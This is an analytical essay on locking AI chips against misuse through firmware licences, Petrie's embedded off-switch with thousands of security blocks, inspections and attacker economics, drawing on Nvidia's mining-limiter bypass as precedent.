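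CNAS recommended introducing protection in stages. Chips going to countries with a high risk of smuggling could get a firmware licence first. Later chips would be tamper-evident, which is useful where inspectors can visit, and the generations after those would move towards tamper-proof hardware. CNAS also wanted the US government to pay outsiders for finding flaws, and suggested a public prize for attacks on the security features of current AI chips.

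A protection only has to last until buyers replace the chip. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years, after which attackers would have to start again on a new design. But PC Gamer noted that a full bypass of the mining limiter on the RTX 3080 Ti took only a year. A chip with a similar weakness would be unprotected for two-thirds of its three-year life. An older chip may also still be very valuable to someone who can't buy a new one.

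### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) addresses the weakness of a single firmware check by proposing thousands of small locks inside each chip. Each lock, or "security block", controls a minor but necessary function, such as doing some of the chip's addition or routing data between its parts.

A block has no allowance when the chip powers on. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authorising body. That body signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block then checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation it permits reduces the allowance by one, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work. An old licence won't work because it matches an old random number, so the main version of this design needs no permanent record of used licences.

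The blocks check licences in their own circuits rather than in firmware, so neither a mistake like driver 470.05 nor the theft of the chipmaker's firmware key would unlock the chip. The circuits hold only a public key, so an attacker who examined them would find no secret to copy.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would need at most 400 million, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the functions they control. For illustration, suppose the attacker can disable a block safely 99.9% of the time and a single mistake ruins the chip. The chance of disabling 5,000 blocks is then

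0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

With a success rate of 99.99%, however, the chance rises to about 61%, so the design's strength depends heavily on how precise attackers can become.

The calculation also assumes that each block has to be opened separately. If all the blocks had the same flaw, one method might open them all. Petrie suggests including several block designs that use different cryptography, and some that use none. A government could also interfere with the chips during manufacture, so he recommends taking a sample of chips apart and comparing them with the approved design.

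Petrie's proposal removes single points of failure from the chip, but Reber's warning about them still applies to the organisation that issues the licences. Someone who stole the private authorising key could unlock every chip that used it. The damage would be especially hard to repair because the matching public key is part of the circuit, and nobody can change it after manufacture. Petrie would divide control of the private key among several organisations and use different keys for different batches of chips. His design also needs secure backups, because losing every copy of the key would leave the chips unusable.

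Unlike the firmware version, the off-switch also can't be added to chips that people already own, and a new design would take years to reach customers. It would need a chipmaker's cooperation, and a fault in the blocks could stop lawful customers from using their chips. The argument for its security is still stronger than the one for the firmware version.

### What an attacker would gain

Halving the speed would cost a farm with 10,000 cards roughly $25,000 a day, based on Smith's figure of about $5 a day for an unrestricted RTX 3060. The closest equivalent for a data-centre GPU is its rental price, which is what a customer would pay to replace lost computing power. Rental prices vary with the model and the contract, so the table uses assumed prices to show the scale.

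| Hardware | Value of one day's use | Daily loss if 10,000 run at half speed | Daily loss if 10,000 stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 mining Ethereum, March 2021 | $5 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Data-centre GPU at $1 an hour | $24 | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Data-centre GPU at $2 an hour | $48 | $240,000 | $480,000 |
| Data-centre GPU at $4 an hour | $96 | $480,000 | $960,000 |

The comparison is rough because Smith's figure is a profit, while a rental price has to cover electricity and other costs. But at $2 an hour, the data-centre operator would lose about ten times as much as the miner from the same reduction in speed. Petrie's licence stops a chip completely, which would double the loss. Developers of the most advanced AI models may use more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Running 100,000 of them at half speed would cost a developer $2.4 million a day, or nearly $900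 million a year.

Miners had the stronger incentive relative to the price of their hardware, though. A loss of $2.50 a day is about 0.8% of the RTX 3060's list price of $329. If a data-centre GPU costs $30,000 (another assumption), a loss of $24 a day is 0.08% of its price. A company that could freely buy or rent more GPUs might do that instead of attacking the limit, just as Chinese buyers found it easier to get an ordinary RTX 5090 than to unlock a 5090 D.

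Whether an attack can be copied matters as much as its total cost. Once NBMiner's developers had found a bypass, any miner could download it, but a physical attack has to be repeated on every chip. At $2 an hour, a GPU's output is worth about $17,500 a year, so unlocking a stopped GPU pays for itself within a year only if it costs less than that. Physical protection can therefore deter people seeking a profit even if a skilled laboratory could open any particular chip.

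The main attacker in Petrie's 2025 paper is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 57,000 GPUs for a year, so anyone who could rent GPUs openly would have no commercial reason to spend it on unlocking 10,000 stolen ones. A government under export controls may not be able to rent them openly, and may want the chips for a military programme whose value doesn't depend on rental prices.

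*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models this kind of decision by comparing the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more groups have a reason to acquire it. Falling costs could also make chip locks less effective. If a dangerous model needs fewer chips each year, an attacker has fewer to unlock, and a slow, expensive method of unlocking them may be enough.

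### What favours the enforcer

Nvidia sold GeForce cards through shops and had no list of which buyers were mining. The market for AI chips is much easier to monitor. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, O'Gara and colleagues report, and only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. A regulator that issued licences for individual chips would also have a list of those chips and their owners.

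A large developer has more to lose than a miner did. It wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, and its staff, buildings and bank accounts are easy for a government to find. It also regularly adopts new software that may need a new driver or firmware, whereas miners could keep an old driver because Ethereum's algorithm hardly changed. Some of the same pressures lead businesses to pay for vGPU licences. Petrie suggests that the US government could get the licensing update onto chips already in use by making it a condition of easy approval for future purchases.

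Inspections would add a check that Nvidia never had for its gaming cards. Suppose a developer has 10,000 tamper-evident chips and has altered 500 of them. An inspector who examines 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the developer altered only 50, the chance falls to about 26%, and the inspector would need to examine roughly 600 chips to restore it to 95%. Inspections are good at catching large-scale cheating, provided that inspectors choose the chips themselves and the seals work. Inspectors can't examine chips that the owner has hidden elsewhere, but a missing chip is a warning, and under Petrie's proposal it would receive no further licences.

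An AI developer that secretly bypassed a licence would be unlikely to share the method, so other companies wouldn't benefit as miners did from NBMiner. But secrecy would also make the bypass harder to fix. Nvidia learned about the mining bypasses because their makers advertised them. A regulator might never hear about a secret one, and couldn't repair the flaw until it did.

Hardly any of these advantages apply to a hostile government that already has the chips. It can refuse inspections and do without Nvidia's support. If it also expects no further legal supply, it has little to lose by attacking the chips openly.

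### Proof that limits can ship, or a warning

Nvidia's record can be read as proof that a chipmaker can put limits on use into mass-market products. The company applied the mining limiter to most of a product line within months, and its signature requirement has kept Nouveau from properly controlling the clocks on some older cards for years. Apple's iPhones similarly block unauthorised applications, as CNAS points out, and Intel On Demand makes customers buy a licence to unlock some processor functions. O'Gara et al. and Al Ramiah et al. cite Intel's system as a commercial precedent for licensing AI chips.

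This reading is right about manufacturing and distribution. Signed firmware, protected counters and expiring licences are familiar, and a chipmaker can make ordinary customers use them without inspecting every building. A limit can also be useful without being perfect, as the invented example of the leaky restriction showed for Nvidia's profits. But this gives little reason to expect limits to hold against strong attackers, because most of these products only had to discourage people who could lose interest or pay for the full version.

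The opposite reading is that such limits wouldn't hold, since Nvidia controlled the chip, the firmware and the driver and still couldn't keep the mining limiter working. Governments have far more money than the developers who defeated it, and at the rental prices assumed above, bypassing a limit on data-centre chips would be worth much more.

One mistake inside the chipmaker can defeat sound cryptography, and the chipmaker may be unable to correct it on chips it has already sold. But some limits are less fragile than others. Miners mostly beat Nvidia's mining limiter by defeating its method of recognising Ethereum, which a clock-cycle licence doesn't need. Nvidia also had only a modest financial reason to repair the limiter. CNAS (2024) renewed its call to reward secure hardware with easier exports, which would give chipmakers a much stronger reason to do the work well.

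Governments would also have to decide how much evasion they could accept. A licence that disables most stolen chips would make smuggling less profitable even if some smugglers defeated it. But if the aim is to keep a rival government from training a particular military model, one successful attack on a few thousand chips could be enough to defeat the policy. A firmware licence like Petrie's 2024 design looks plausible for reducing smuggling, especially for companies that accept inspections and want to keep buying chips. Relying on it to stop a rival government would be reckless without much stronger hardware, and the embedded off-switch so far exists only as a design.
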